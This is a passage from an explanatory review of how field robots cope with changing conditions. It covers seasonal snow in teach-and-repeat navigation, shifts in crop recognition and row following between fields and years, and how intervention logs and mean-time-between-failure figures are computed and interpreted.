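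With the January map, however, the radar program never lost its position while driving. In the replay tests from the same forest, it lost its position at the start of almost every pairing that involved winter data. The most likely reason is that the live trial began beside a building, which gives a radar something distinctive to match, whereas the replayed routes ran mostly along forest roads.

Lidar localization worked despite the tilt but had trouble with the map from November, when the ploughed road had no snowbanks. By March the banks were up to 3 m high. The matching step pairs every scan point with the nearest point in the map, so points on a new bank get paired wrongly and skew the position estimate. Discarding the worst 30% of pairs is enough to handle a parked truck, but banks on both sides of a road probably fill more than 30% of the scan. The team therefore discarded every lidar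 return lower than 1.5 m above the sensor, or about 2.6 m above the ground. The remaining trees and other tall objects were enough to restore localization. Boxan and colleagues warn that the fix may not work on tundra, where little grows tall. The team also devised it during the trial, after seeing the failure.

Even a perfect position estimate would not have got the robot round the whole route, because in March, on tracks in deep snow, it could not repeat a turn on the spot that it had made on wheels in November. When it got stuck there while using the November map, a person moved it further along the path, but the radar program didn't find its position again. Norlab's own short account, *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025), rates the changed ground as a greater difficulty than localization. As in the replays, the effect of the season is mixed with that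 of the change from wheels to tracks.

The measurements are incomplete because a logging fault lost the satellite positions for the one repeat that finished unaided, and a flat battery corrupted the lidar logs. For the January map, the radar program estimated a typical (root-mean-square) distance from the path of 0.15 m, while the satellite receivers gave 0.77 m. The team suspects that the satellite measurements had shifted between January and March, since their median offset was 0.57 m to one side. Removing a constant offset of that size would still leave $\sqrt{0.77^2 - 0.57^2} \approx 0.5$ m, more than three times the program's estimate. Wheel slip probably accounts for some of the rest, because the largest errors occurred just before and after the person took over.

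The published autonomy rates are also hard to interpret. For the November map, the paper reports a rate of 84.1% but only 218 m of autonomous driving on a 577 m route, which is 38% of the route. The higher figure may be a percentage of the distance covered before the team gave up.

### A snowfall in 2021 and a return in autumn

The earlier trial by Baril and colleagues in the same forest had more runs and much shorter gaps between teaching and repeating. In March and April 2021, the robot made 14 repeats of three routes, 18.8 km in all, between 27 and 88 hours after teaching. It drove by day and by night, in rain and falling snow. People intervened four times, once for a flat battery and three times because the program had lost track of the robot's position.

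The robot averaged one intervention per 4.7 km, but all three localization failures occurred in the 6.8 km driven on 1 April, when it snowed, and none in the other 12 km. Two were failed starts at a cabin in the woods. In the third, the position estimate drifted until the robot hit a tree.

Baril and colleagues found no link between snowfall and accuracy at the time, although they had expected falling snow to interfere with the lidar. The snow on the ground caused the trouble. To measure its effect, they calculated the share of each scan's points that lay within half a metre of a point in the map. This share dropped sharply at the cabin after the snowfall. It was also low around a garage, where ploughs kept reshaping the snowbanks, but the program never lost the robot's position there because the walls of the garage and nearby buildings provided enough fixed structure for matching. The amount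 of change alone therefore doesn't predict a failure.

On the trails, the estimated position also sometimes jumped ahead by up to half a metre, because a scan taken along a corridor of similar trees fits the map almost equally well if the program slides it forward or back. A bridge or a junction removed the ambiguity. Boxan and colleagues did not find this ambiguity to be a major influence in their later study, which used a lidar with 128 beams instead of 32.

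The team returned in autumn 2021 and tried the same winter maps, by then 209 days old. The robot repeated two of the three routes, although on one a person had to steer it around concrete blocks that the forest's managers had put there. On the third, the program needed several attempts to find the robot's starting position, and then the robot got stuck in a mud pit that nobody had noticed when teaching the route in snow.

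The age of a map is a poor measure of how much has changed since it was made. A 209-day-old map worked on two routes, but a 113-day-old map failed on another until the team altered the program, and a map less than three days old failed after one snowfall. Lidar may handle a loss of snow since mapping better than a gain, because new snowbanks hide what is behind them. In the replays, Boxan and colleagues attribute WILN's higher errors mainly to snow in the new scans rather than to the old maps, though one October drive in the *FoMo* test went wrong on a January map.

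### Cameras that store several versions of a place

Even a few hours between teaching and repeating a route can be difficult for camera-based systems. The first camera-based teach-and-repeat system, which Baril and colleagues date to 2010, could repeat a route in the Canadian High Arctic up to 10 hours after teaching, limited mainly by changes in light. Pomerleau (2022) notes that the low sun at such latitudes casts long shadows that move quickly. In *Expanding the Limits of Vision‐based Localization for Long‐term Route‐following Autonomy*, Paton, Pomerleau and colleagues (2017) report more than 26 km of repeats over several days. On deep snow, however, their program found features almost only on the horizon, which made the position estimates inaccurate and the steering unstable.

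One remedy is to store how each place looks under several conditions. Linegar, Churchill and Newman (2015), in *Work Smart, Not Hard*, call each stored version an *experience*. In the original scheme, the robot compares its camera image with the stored experiences of the place and saves a new one if none match. A place might have one experience for a sunny morning, another for dusk and a third for snow.

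*Selective memory* (MacTavish, Paton and Barfoot, 2018) describes a 100-day trial that included night driving, snow, spring and summer. Every drive adds a layer of landmarks to the map, and the robot's software can use landmarks from several layers at once to find its position. An image from May may have little in common with one from January, but each drive resembles the one before it, so the drives in between, called bridging experiences, connect the two.

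The recordings published by UTIAS, the University of Toronto institute where the team worked, show how often the robot repeated its routes. One set covers 136 runs of a 160 m loop between 31 January and 27 May 2017, an average of more than one a day, though some runs did not complete the loop. The other covers 39 runs of a 260 m path over 30 hours. As it got dark, the robot drove the path every 10 to 14 minutes between 21:00 and 21:58. It did not drive between 22:40 and 04:29, when the light hardly changed.

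With bridging experiences, the program usually has to match the current scene only to one recorded a day or less earlier, so a hundred days of successful repeats does not show that the robot could repeat the route after a 100-day gap. Baril and colleagues say the method works as long as the robot repeats the route faster than the scene changes. That suits a delivery robot with a daily round, but a robot that stays in its shed for the winter, or through one heavy snowfall, has no experience recent enough to match the changed scene.

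The number of stored layers grows with every drive, and the program has only a fraction of a second to compare an image with them. MacTavish and colleagues choose which layers to compare using collaborative filtering, a technique from recommender systems. A film service, for example, uses it to suggest films liked by viewers who share your tastes. Here, past drives roughly correspond to the viewers and landmarks to the films. If the current image matches landmarks that the robot also matched on two snowy afternoons, other landmarks from those afternoons are likely to match too. The method needs no training data or weather labels.

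Learned features may reduce the need for bridging. In a doctoral thesis, Gridseth (2022) replaced hand-written feature detectors with a neural network and used it to steer a robot in all lighting conditions and from late summer through autumn. The experiments covered 87.7 km of driving. However, training such a network requires pairs of images of the same place in different conditions, with the exact change of position between them. *Keeping an Eye on Things* (2021) took its 200,000 training examples from the two Toronto datasets, which bridging experiences had aligned. The daily driving therefore had to happen before the network could be trained, although the features also worked in new areas in Gridseth's tests.

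### Maps that change on every pass

A robot can also keep one map up to date instead of storing many versions. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ways to manage a map, all using hand-designed features.

Their robot doesn't calculate its position in space. During teaching it stores an image, with its features, at regular distances along the path. During a repeat, odometry indicates which stored image to use, and the program matches its features to those in the live image. Each matched pair gives a horizontal shift. If 60 pairs agree on 12 pixels and 40 others give scattered values, the program takes 12 pixels as the true shift and steers to reduce it. This vote also sorts the stored features into those that matched correctly, those that matched wrongly and those that did not match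 at all. The eight strategies use this information differently:

| Strategy | Removed after a pass | Added after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Static | nothing | nothing |
| Latest | everything | all features in the new image |
| Aggressive | unmatched and wrongly matched features | features from the new image |
| Strict | wrongly matched features | the same number of new ones |
| Summary | wrongly matched features | 10% of those in the new image, so the map grows |
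| Multiple | nothing | a whole alternative map, if too few features match |
| Score-based | features with the lowest scores | the same number of new ones |
| FreMEn | features with the lowest average scores | the same number of new ones |

In the best version of the score-based strategy, a feature gains a point for each correct match and loses one for each wrong match. An unmatched feature keeps its score, which presumably protects features that show up only at certain hours. Each place has 500 features, and the program replaces 25 of them on each pass. It prefers new features that look unlike those already in the map, since these are harder to confuse, and this gave significantly better results than choosing at random.

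FreMEn, short for Frequency Map Enhancement, also records when each match occurred. It looks for regular cycles in a feature's record and describes the score as a sum of waves:

$$s(t) \approx a_0 + \sum_j a_j \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{T_j} + \phi_j\right).$$

Here $a_0$ is the average score, and each wave has a period $T_j$, a strength $a_j$ and a timing $\phi_j$. Before a drive, the program calculates every feature's score for that hour and uses the features with the highest scores. A feature might match well around midnight and badly around noon. Its points roughly cancel out, so the score-based strategy rates it as mediocre all day. FreMEn can fit a 24-hour wave with a strength of 1, which predicts a score of 0.97 at 11 p.m. and −1 at noon, so the program uses the feature at night and leaves it out by day.

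Halodová and colleagues collected their data in a small forest park in Czechia. Over three months, a tracked robot with a searchlight drove a short loop 178 times, in weather from cloudless to light rain. The researchers then replayed the images through all the strategies and compared the calculated shifts with shifts people had marked by hand. FreMEn did best and the score-based strategy came second.

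This ranking is tentative for several reasons. Only the static, latest and score-based strategies steered the robot, so the top-ranked strategy's result comes from replay alone. The team tried several settings for the top two strategies, which gave them more chances to do well on the same images. The significance test also treats the images as independent, although neighbouring images from one drive tend to share errors. The live drives support part of the ranking. Navigation with the static map failed when day turned to night, while the score-based map guided the robot through sessions that began in the late afternoon and ended in the dark.

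Three months of data are enough to find a daily cycle, which repeats about ninety times. They aren't enough to establish a yearly cycle, because the program can't distinguish one from a lasting change without data from the same season in a second year. The trial therefore supports predicting the changes between day and night, but it doesn't test whether the program can predict winter conditions.

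### How small errors build up in an updated map

The latest-map strategy did surprisingly badly, even though it always had the most recent view of the path. The program never lines up a new image perfectly with the old one, so when it replaces old features with new ones, it stores the new ones slightly out of place, and each later pass adds more error. Halodová and colleagues cite earlier field researchers who called this the "photocopy of a photocopy" problem.

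A simple model shows how fast the errors grow. Let $m_k$ be the map's sideways offset from the taught path after $k$ passes and $\varepsilon_k$ the alignment error on the next pass. If the program replaces the whole map each time, then

$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

If the errors are random, with a typical size of 1 cm, they partly cancel, and after 178 passes the map is typically off by $\sqrt{178} \approx 13$ cm. If the camera also has a constant bias of half a centimetre, that alone adds 89 cm. Now suppose the program replaces only a share $r$ of the features and aligns each image with the average of the whole map:

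$$m_{k+1} = (1-r)\,m_k + r\,(m_k + \varepsilon_k) = m_k + r\,\varepsilon_k.$$

With $r = 0.05$, as in the best score-based map, the random part shrinks to 0.7 cm and the bias to 4.5 cm. Gradual replacement slows the drift by a factor of twenty but doesn't stop it. It also slows adaptation, since the program needs at least 20 passes to renew the whole map, whereas a snowfall can change the scene overnight.

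Halodová and colleagues noticed the drift only after several passes, and they point out that it may not show at all on a straight path. A one-day test could easily miss it. A single bad match can also do damage at once. If someone stands in front of the camera and the program miscalculates the shift, it stores new features that are consistent with each other but all in the wrong place.

The Toronto researchers guard against drift by expressing every later experience relative to the taught drive, with an estimate of the uncertainty, so that their program doesn't treat the newest copy as the truth. Baril and colleagues avoided the problem by not updating their map during repeats. They worried that snow settles too unevenly on trees, roofs and ground for an update to be safe, and they accepted that the map would go out of date.

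### Help that the averages leave out

All these robots had people nearby, who began helping before the robots set off. In both Quebec trials, a snowmobile packed down the trail first. In 2021, visual markers by the garage helped place the robot at its correct starting position, and runs that started at the cabin, which had no markers, began with larger errors. The Czech team watched or tracked its robot, and whenever navigation failed or the robot strayed too far, they switched to another map strategy and restarted the session.

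The choice of route also matters. Each of these trials used one to three routes that the researchers picked and knew well, and a different building, bridge or sharp turn could have changed the outcome. Repeating the same route does little to fix this, because even 178 passes of a loop in a park provide evidence only about that loop.

Some failures were unrelated to navigation. On the night of 31 March 2021, the Quebec robot's battery died 0.8 km into a 1.4 km route. The team brought a petrol generator to recharge it and drove the robot back manually.

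## Crop recognition and row following tested across fields, years and growth stages

A teach-and-repeat robot needs a place to look much as it did before. A crop field rarely does, because seedlings grow into a closed canopy within one season and the farmer may sow a different crop the following year. The rows also look alike. Weeding and scouting robots therefore often steer by the plants in front of them, and they must tell crops from weeds in each new image. Researchers can check whether these skills carry over by training the software on some fields or years and testing it on others.

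### Labelling a field pixel by pixel

To decide where to spray or hoe, the software labels every pixel of an image as crop, weed or background, a task called *semantic segmentation*. A neural network learns to do this from images in which people have outlined the plants. For each pixel of a new image, it calculates a probability for each class and picks the most probable one. *WeedsGalore* (Celikkan, Kunzmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that such labels suit spraying, which treats whole patches, while a machine that pulls up single weeds also has to tell neighbouring plants apart.

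The usual score is *intersection over union* (IoU). For weeds, it is the number of pixels that both the software and the human labeller marked as weed, divided by the number that at least one of them marked:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of weed pixels the software found, $FN$ the number it missed, and $FP$ the number of other pixels it wrongly marked as weed. In an image of 1,000 pixels, 50 might show weeds. If the software finds 30 of them, misses the other 20 and marks 10 crop pixels as weeds, the weed IoU is 30/(30 + 10 + 20) = 0.5. The overall accuracy is 97%, because 970 of the 1,000 pixels have the right label. Software that never marked any weeds would still be 95% accurate, with a weed IoU of zero. The mean IoU is the average of the IoUs for all classes.

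### An unseen year and an unseen field

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAWSeg*, photographed two barley fields in Western Australia from a drone every year from 2020 to 2023. They then trained and tested one network in three ways:

| Test | Mean IoU | Crop IoU | Weed IoU | Other IoU | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fields and years, separate blocks of land | 0.756 | 0.847 | 0.635 | 0.794 | 0.946 |
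| Trained on one field, tested on the other (both directions) | 0.712, 0.718 | 0.840, 0.846 | 0.576, 0.584 | 0.724, 0.724 | 0.937, 0.939 |
| Trained on 2020–2022, tested on 2023 | 0.692 | 0.832 | 0.544 | 0.700 | 0.936 |

Weed IoU for 2023 was 0.632 in one field and 0.638 in the other when the training data included other blocks from that year, but 0.544 when it didn't. This suggests that 2023 was not a hard year in itself. Some of the drop may come from training on three years of data instead of four, but most of it probably comes from testing on a season missing from the training data.

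If the network misses about as many weed pixels as it wrongly marks as weed, the share of weed pixels it finds is $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. On that assumption, it missed 22% of weed pixels in familiar years and 30% in the new one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the weeds, whose shape, density and mixing with the crop vary from year to year. The crop score held up well, but the "other" class, which includes soil and wheel tracks, lost about as much as the weed class (0.094 against 0.091). The two losses may partly come from the same mistakes, since a weed pixel labelled as soil lowers both scores.

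The published margin of error for the unseen year, ±0.007, covers differences between parts of the two fields in 2023. It doesn't measure how much one year differs from another, because the team held out only one. Holding out each of the four years in turn would have given four estimates from the same images. The test also kept the light fairly constant. The drone flew between 10:30 and 14:30, and the team repeated stretches when the light changed noticeably and calibrated the images against a reference panel. A robot that works from dawn to dusk would face a larger shift in light.

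Celikkan and colleagues found a much larger drop in maize. They trained a network on drone images of a field in Potsdam, Germany, from May and June 2023, and tested it on another field in the same district in 2024, at a later growth stage. In the first field, the mean IoU was 79% with ordinary colour images and 83% with two extra bands of light. In the second field it was 53%. The weed IoU fell from over 70% to 55%, and the maize IoU from around 70% to 36%. Recognition of the crop fell more than recognition of the weeds, so the barley result is not a general rule. Mistaking maize for weeds is also the more expensive error if a robot then sprays the maize.

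Several conditions changed at once. The second field was a herbicide trial, so weeds had overrun half the plots and mostly disappeared from the rest. The test images were cut from a stitched map of the field, while the network was trained on single photographs. The score was also computed from only 90 m² of labelled ground.

The network's confidence became less reliable too. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about half a percentage point in the first field to 13 points in the second. Celikkan and colleagues also tried averaging five predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. This raised the maize IoU to 50% and cut the gap to 9 points. A sprayer could be programmed to hold back wherever the network is unsure, but the network's confidence is a weaker guide in an unfamiliar field.

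### Why overall accuracy barely moves

In the barley test, overall accuracy fell by only one point in the unseen year, while the weed IoU fell by nine. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of weed pixels. Suppose weeds make up 5% of a field's pixels, the share of weed pixels the software misses rises from 22% to 30%, and false alarms rise by the same number of pixels. Accuracy then drops by about 0.8 of a point, so a farmer who sees only the accuracy figure would hardly notice that the software had missed about a third more weed pixels.

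The published accuracies are also too high to fit the IoU scores beside them. Each mislabelled pixel counts as an error for two classes, the true one and the predicted one. If $m$ is the highest IoU of any class, the accuracy $a$ over the same pixels can't exceed

$$a \le \frac{2m}{1+m}.$$

In the unseen year, $m$ was 0.832, so accuracy could be at most 0.908, not 0.936. Perhaps the team averaged the two scores differently, but the IoU scores are still the better guide to how many weeds a sprayer would miss.

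### Steering between rows of maize

The labelling tests were replay tests, whereas row-following trials are closed-loop. Small robots can drive under the leaves of tall maize, between rows about 0.75 m apart. According to *Lessons from Deploying CropFollow++* (2024), satellite positioning is less accurate there and leaf clutter makes lidar noisy.

CropFollow++ steers such a robot with one camera. A neural network produces three heat maps of where the left row, the right row and their vanishing point probably lie in the image. The program uses the peak of each map to calculate how far the robot is from the middle and which way it is heading. *Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues, 2021) reported that an earlier version needed an intervention every 485 m on average, against 286 m for a lidar system. *Demonstrating CropFollow++* (Sivakumar,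 Gasparino and colleagues, 2024) then compared the two camera versions over about 1.9 km each in late-season fields, where the new one had 13 collisions and the old one 33.

*LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) tested CropFollow++ again in a field of flowering maize in Brazil, together with a lidar program called CROW and its own new program. Each program made 12 runs along rows of 74.6 m. After a collision, a person put the robot back in the middle of the row. In a separate test, each program made 15 runs past an 8.7 m gap in the left-hand row.

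| Program | Main sensor | Collisions per run | Distance per collision | Gap crossed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropFollow++ | camera | 5.3 | 14 m | 1 of 15 |
| CROW | lidar | 6.5 | 11 m | 8 of 15 |
| LeCropFollow | camera | 5.1 | 15 m | 14 of 15 |

Both older programs did worse than in their original reports. CropFollow++ originally had 13 collisions in 1.9 km, or one every 146 m, and its collision rate in the new study was ten times as high. Unfamiliarity with the software probably doesn't explain this, because two CropFollow++ developers also worked on the new study and the team tuned both older programs' controllers for the field. Tommaselli and colleagues blame rough ground and dense leaves, and note that earlier tests typically used flatter, more uniform fields. Growth stage alone can't be the cause, since the original CropFollow++ comparison also took place late in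 the season, with leaves often blocking the camera.

Another 12 runs after the harvest suggest that the ground mattered a great deal. Most of the foliage was gone, but LeCropFollow still averaged 4.8 collisions per run, statistically indistinguishable from the earlier 5.1.

The gap exposed a weakness in CropFollow++. When a row disappears, the program's heat maps blur, but it still steers by the peak of each one as if that peak were certain. LeCropFollow passes the whole heat map to a second network, which predicts the outcome of many possible steering commands a few steps ahead. This second network was trained entirely in a simulation with plain coloured cylinders in place of maize. Without the planning step, LeCropFollow did worse in the gap than CropFollow++. The result is impressive, but all the runs passed the same gap, so it shows little about gaps of other shapes and lengths.

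The team also used recorded sensor data to sort every collision by cause. Misread images or blocked views caused 29 collisions for LeCropFollow and 70 for CropFollow++. In ordinary rows, though, the two programs collided almost equally often. The remaining collisions came from uneven ground, fallen stalks, poor starting positions and steering that could not keep up, and better vision does little to prevent these. The developers sorted the collisions themselves after the trials, so the counts by cause are less certain than the total.

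### Four departures in 4.5 km

de Silva, Cielniak and Gao (2023), in *A Vision-Based Navigation System for Arable Fields*, report a median distance from the ideal line of 3.3 cm over 4.5 km in a sugar beet field. The robot followed ten rows twice, once when the plants had at most four leaves and once when they had six or more. This was a big step up from *Deep learning-based Crop Row Detection for Infield Navigation of Agri-Robots* (2022), in which the same group's robot followed a row for up to 6 m. The error hardly changed with growth: the rows averaged 3.2 cm at the early stage and 3.4 cm at the later one.

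Four times, though, the robot left its row and headed for the next one, and a person had to take over. In one case, a wheel had dropped into a hole left by a large rock. In the other three, missing or stunted plants had left a stretch of row empty, so the program locked on to the neighbouring row. De Silva and colleagues describe all four cases but exclude them from the accuracy figures, and say that including them would have made a negligible difference.

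They are probably right. If the robot had strayed by half a metre for 5 m each time, the four departures would have added about 0.2 cm to the mean error and almost nothing to the median. The error figure therefore can't support a claim of reliable autonomy, because it measures how well the robot follows a row while it is on the right one.

The departures occurred once per 1.1 km on average. At the 60 cm row spacing the team used in a simulated field, a hectare contains almost 17 km of rows, so a robot covering every row would need rescuing about 15 times. Four departures are too few for a precise estimate. If they occur at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 4 km to more than two per kilometre.

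The study's evidence for covering a whole field comes from simulation, where the robot drove along 74 of 80 rows. The team tested turns between rows separately in the real field. Tractors often sow a band of crop around the edge of a field, and a robot turning at the end of each inner row would drive over that band.

Young plants can also be hard to follow. *Towards Autonomous Visual Navigation in Arable Fields* (2021) reports an average deviation of 3.8 cm across five crops. Sugar beet was the hardest, partly because the plants were still small and the program struggled to find the crop lines.

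### Wider training data and larger models

The maize study suggests that the relevance of training images matters more than their number. Celikkan and colleagues trained the same network on several image collections and tested each version in the 2024 field. The weed IoU was 0.2% after training on 1,753 hand-held photographs of maize and weeds, 0.3% after training on drone images of sugar beet, and 55% after training on 104 drone images of maize from the first Potsdam field. Neither the right crop nor the right viewpoint was enough by itself. The successful training set also came from the same drone and district as the test images, so the result is weak evidence that the network would work on a distant farm.

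*DepthCropSeg++* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) took the idea much further, adding about 17,000 images to 11,406 that people had labelled by hand. For most of the new images, a program that estimates depth from a single photograph separated plants from the ground, and people discarded the bad results. The finished model has a mean IoU of 93.1%, against 92.8% for a version trained only on the hand-labelled images. It separates plants from everything else, so it can measure ground cover but cannot identify which plants a weeding robot should kill. It processed only 1.4 images per second on a workstation, and at that rate a robot moving at 0.9 m/s would travel over 60 cm between images.

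The 93.1% is weak evidence of performance in new conditions, because 5,998 of the 6,760 test images come from the same public collections as the hand-labelled training images. The best quantitative test of robustness uses 47 night-time images of soybeans, a crop that was absent from training. The large model had a mean IoU of 90.1% on these images, and the version trained on hand-labelled images had 89.6%. Both results are good, but the extra data added only half a point. The 99.9% on dense canopies is less impressive than it looks, because every pixel in those images should be labelled as plant.

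Zhang and colleagues also show convincing pictures of potted soybeans in dim light, ornamental plants photographed with a phone, and wheat and maize at night, but they give no scores for these. Without a count of failures on a fixed set of images, the pictures show only that success is possible, not how often it happens. The paper's examples of failure include poles labelled as plants, dead weeds labelled as healthy ones and, in near darkness, clods of soil labelled as vegetation.

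### Adapting to a new field without labels

Labels are expensive because outlining crops and diseases often takes an agronomist. *Domain adaptation* tries to manage with few or none from the new field. Hu and colleagues describe it for covariate shift, with $p_s(x)$ as the distribution of the training images and $p_t(x)$ as that of the new field. One of the simplest methods gives each training image a weight of

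$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

If overcast images make up 10% of the training set but 40% of the images from the new field, each overcast training image gets a weight of four. Weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the training set or fix labels that have changed.

Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues, in *AdaCropFollow*, use the regular spacing of crop rows in place of labels. For a level camera at height $h$, two rows a distance $D$ apart should be

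$$u = \frac{D\,(H-c_v)}{h}$$

pixels apart at the bottom of the image, where $H$ is the image height and $c_v$ the height coordinate of the camera's optical centre, both in pixels. With rows 0.75 m apart, a camera 40 cm up and an image 224 pixels high centred at 112, $u$ is 210 pixels. The program runs the old network on 1,000 unlabelled images from the new field, less than a minute of driving. It keeps those in which the predicted rows fit the expected spacing to within 25% and pass a few similar checks, adjusts the predicted points to match the geometry exactly, and retrains part of the network on them. It repeats this five times, which takes about five minutes on a computer that fits on the robot.

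The network had been trained on early-season maize, and the team tested it on three sets of late-season images and an orchard. Assuming rows 0.75 m apart, the average error in the robot's position between the maize rows was 13–20 cm for CropFollow++ without adaptation and 4–6 cm for the adapted network. A method that chose training images only by the network's confidence left errors of 8–16 cm. Checking the geometry probably helps because it can reject confident mistakes that the other method would feed back into training.

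Part of the gain over CropFollow++ may come from a newer image-processing network rather than from adaptation. The tests also used recorded images, with 100 hand-labelled frames for each site, taken from the same drives as the adaptation images. They show that the program can adjust to a particular field in the light at that time. They did not test whether the adjusted network would steer a robot past a gap or still work two weeks later. The method needs the old network to get some images right at the start, so it may fail where the shift is greatest.

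### Near-infrared light and lidar

Leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly and absorb red light, while soil reflects the two more evenly. Many programs therefore calculate an index such as

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{NIR - R}{NIR + R},$$

where $NIR$ and $R$ are the brightness in the two bands. If a cloud halves both, the index stays the same. This should make it steadier than colour under changing light. It separates leaves from soil better than it separates one leaf from another, however, and a weeding robot needs both.

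The measured gains are modest. In the first Potsdam field, adding near-infrared and a neighbouring band raised the weed IoU from 72% to 77% with one type of network and from 70% to 73% with another, though the second network's maize score fell slightly. In the barley fields, the extra bands added one or two points on weeds for networks of the same design. All these comparisons use test images from the same fields and years as the training images. Neither study reports a comparison of colour and near-infrared on its unseen year or field, so the argument that these sensors help with distribution shift is based mostly on the physics.

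The evidence for lidar is mixed. In the Brazilian maize, the lidar program CROW collided more often than either camera program in ordinary rows, but it crossed the gap far more often than CropFollow++. Its scan covered an area three metres square, so when the left-hand row disappeared, CROW could often steer by another row nearby.

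## Intervention logs and what they say about reliability

The collision counts from the maize trials are a simple form of *intervention log*, a record of each occasion on which a person had to help a robot. A fuller log also gives the time, the robot's task, what went wrong and what the person did about it. Engineers usually condense such a log into the *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which is the operating time $T$ divided by the number of failures $k$:

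$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{T}{k}.$$

Researchers who count interventions report the mean time between them, though many use distance instead of time. The result depends on what they count as a failure and which hours they count as operation, and these choices can change it several hundredfold.

### One log, twelve answers

In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) describe software that sends a robot on inspection rounds. They ran it for 49 days in the summer of 2023 on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, in a robotics test hall in Oxfordshire. At 11:00 and 15:00 each weekday, the robot visited nine inspection points to take pictures and measure temperature and humidity. It completed 84 missions, including extra ones for visitors, and walked 13.6 km in 13 hours.

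The team logged 25 interventions, by which it meant any change a person made to the state of the system. Twelve were minor, such as edits to the map or faults in the logging. Nine were serious, such as restarting the navigation program or correcting the robot's position in its map. The team called the other four fatal, because someone had to restart all the software or the computer itself. Dividing by each count gives these averages:

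| Measured in | All 25 interventions | 13 serious or fatal | 4 fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 2 days | 3.8 days | 12 days |
| Time on missions | 31 minutes | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
| Distance | 0.54 km | 1.05 km | 3.4 km |
| Missions | 3.4 | 6.5 | 21 |

Staniaszek and colleagues published a figure of 78 hours, which excludes minor interventions. That exclusion is reasonable because many of them were ordinary use. The figure must be based on calendar time, since the robot worked for only 13 hours in total. The longest stretch without a serious or fatal intervention was 14 days, but a two-week schedule contained only about 20 missions, or less than four hours of work.

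Calendar time is still the right denominator for some faults. Several interventions came from a localization bug that appeared only after the computer had run long enough to heat up and the processor had slowed down. The team thinks it might never have found this bug in a short trial. Leg wear is more likely to depend on distance, and failures to dock at a charger on the number of attempts, so a single average can't represent all of these faults well.

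In 2024, the team ran almost the same system for 35 days in the hall of a fusion reactor, with six serious or fatal interventions. Five came from a bug in one program that sometimes shut everything down when an operator reconnected. Operators reconnected more often there because building work kept changing the schedule. The team suspects that the same bug caused three of the four fatal interventions in the test hall. If so, it caused eight of the nine fatal interventions in the two deployments, and the old failure rate would be a poor guide to the rate after a fix.

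### Rescue robots and month-long indoor runs

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, collected two years of failures from 13 robots and found an average of 8 hours between them. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, had 15 robots and three years of data, and the average rose to 24 hours. They also reported *availability*, the share of time in which a robot is fit for use. If $D$ is the average downtime after a failure, then

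$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF} + D}.$$

The robots' availability of 54% implies that, on average, a robot worked for 24 hours and was then out of action for about 20. These times varied so widely that Carlson and colleagues did not consider the averages reliable predictors.

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, combined 13 studies of military and search-and-rescue robots. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on the definition of failure. Common problems included unstable control systems, poor wireless links, too little bandwidth for video, and bodies designed and tested for a narrow range of conditions. Using a robot outside that range is a form of distribution shift. The need for video means people were evidently steering at least some of these robots, so the 6-to-20-hour figure mostly reflects breakdowns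 and does not show how often an autonomous robot would have gotten lost.

Indoor robots later ran for weeks. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) ran robots in offices and a care home for a total of 104 days and 116 km. They mainly measured total system lifetime, the time until the robot had a failure it could not recover from or an expert had to step in without being asked. The team's 36 runs in 2014 lasted 28 hours on average. After a year of software work, seven runs in 2015 averaged almost nine days, and the longest lasted 28 days.

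The 28-day run is less remarkable than it sounds, because the longest of seven runs would last 23 days on average if failures occurred at random about every nine days. The lifetime measure also doesn't count the times the robot asked for help. When a person or object pressed its bumper, the robot could not drive and had to ask people nearby to push it clear. The 2015 log contains 325 such recovery attempts, 148 of which failed.

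In *Sobi*, Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) report a similar test of a campus guide robot. They designed it for use indoors and outdoors, but the 16-day test took place on one floor of a building because the robot could not cross the 2 to 3 cm door sills. The campus was still under construction during the project, and the team had assumed the doorways would be accessible. The robot drove 66.6 km in 65 hours of motion. People intervened four times unasked and nine times after the robot sent a message asking for help.

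The published average lifetime of 57 hours is again in calendar time and counts only the four unrequested interventions. The robot needed unrequested help once every 16 hours of motion, and help of either kind once every five. Software errors caused three of the four unrequested interventions, and a failed docking caused the other. The robot's nine requests for help were more frequent when the building had changed since the robot mapped it, for example when doors that had been closed were open. The lifetime figure therefore excludes the requests, which were the interventions most related to distribution shift.

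### Outdoor logs from 2025 and 2026

Interventions are far more frequent in forests. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 tree-measuring missions by ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in Finland, Switzerland and the UK. A safety operator followed the robot with a remote control. The paper's table adds up to 67 interventions in 4.1 km and 2.8 hours, or one every 62 m and every two and a half minutes. Most were short, so the robot walked by itself more than 90% of the time.

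*PIVOT* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge which ground a robot can cross. It reports an average of 413 m between interventions over five trials, compared with 69 m for a method that relied on the shape of the ground. The improvement is probably real, but the 413 m average is based on only three interventions. Even if they occurred at random, the true average could be anywhere from about 140 m to 2 km.

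The forest figure and the *PIVOT* figure also come from different formulas. Mattamala and colleagues average the stretches of autonomous walking, whereas *PIVOT* divides the autonomous distance by the number of interventions. On the first Finnish mission, two interventions separated three stretches that averaged 85 m. The *PIVOT* formula would give 127 m for the same walk. Mattamala and colleagues also count all the operator's commands within ten seconds as one intervention, and they list the whole length of a mission as the average if it had no interventions.

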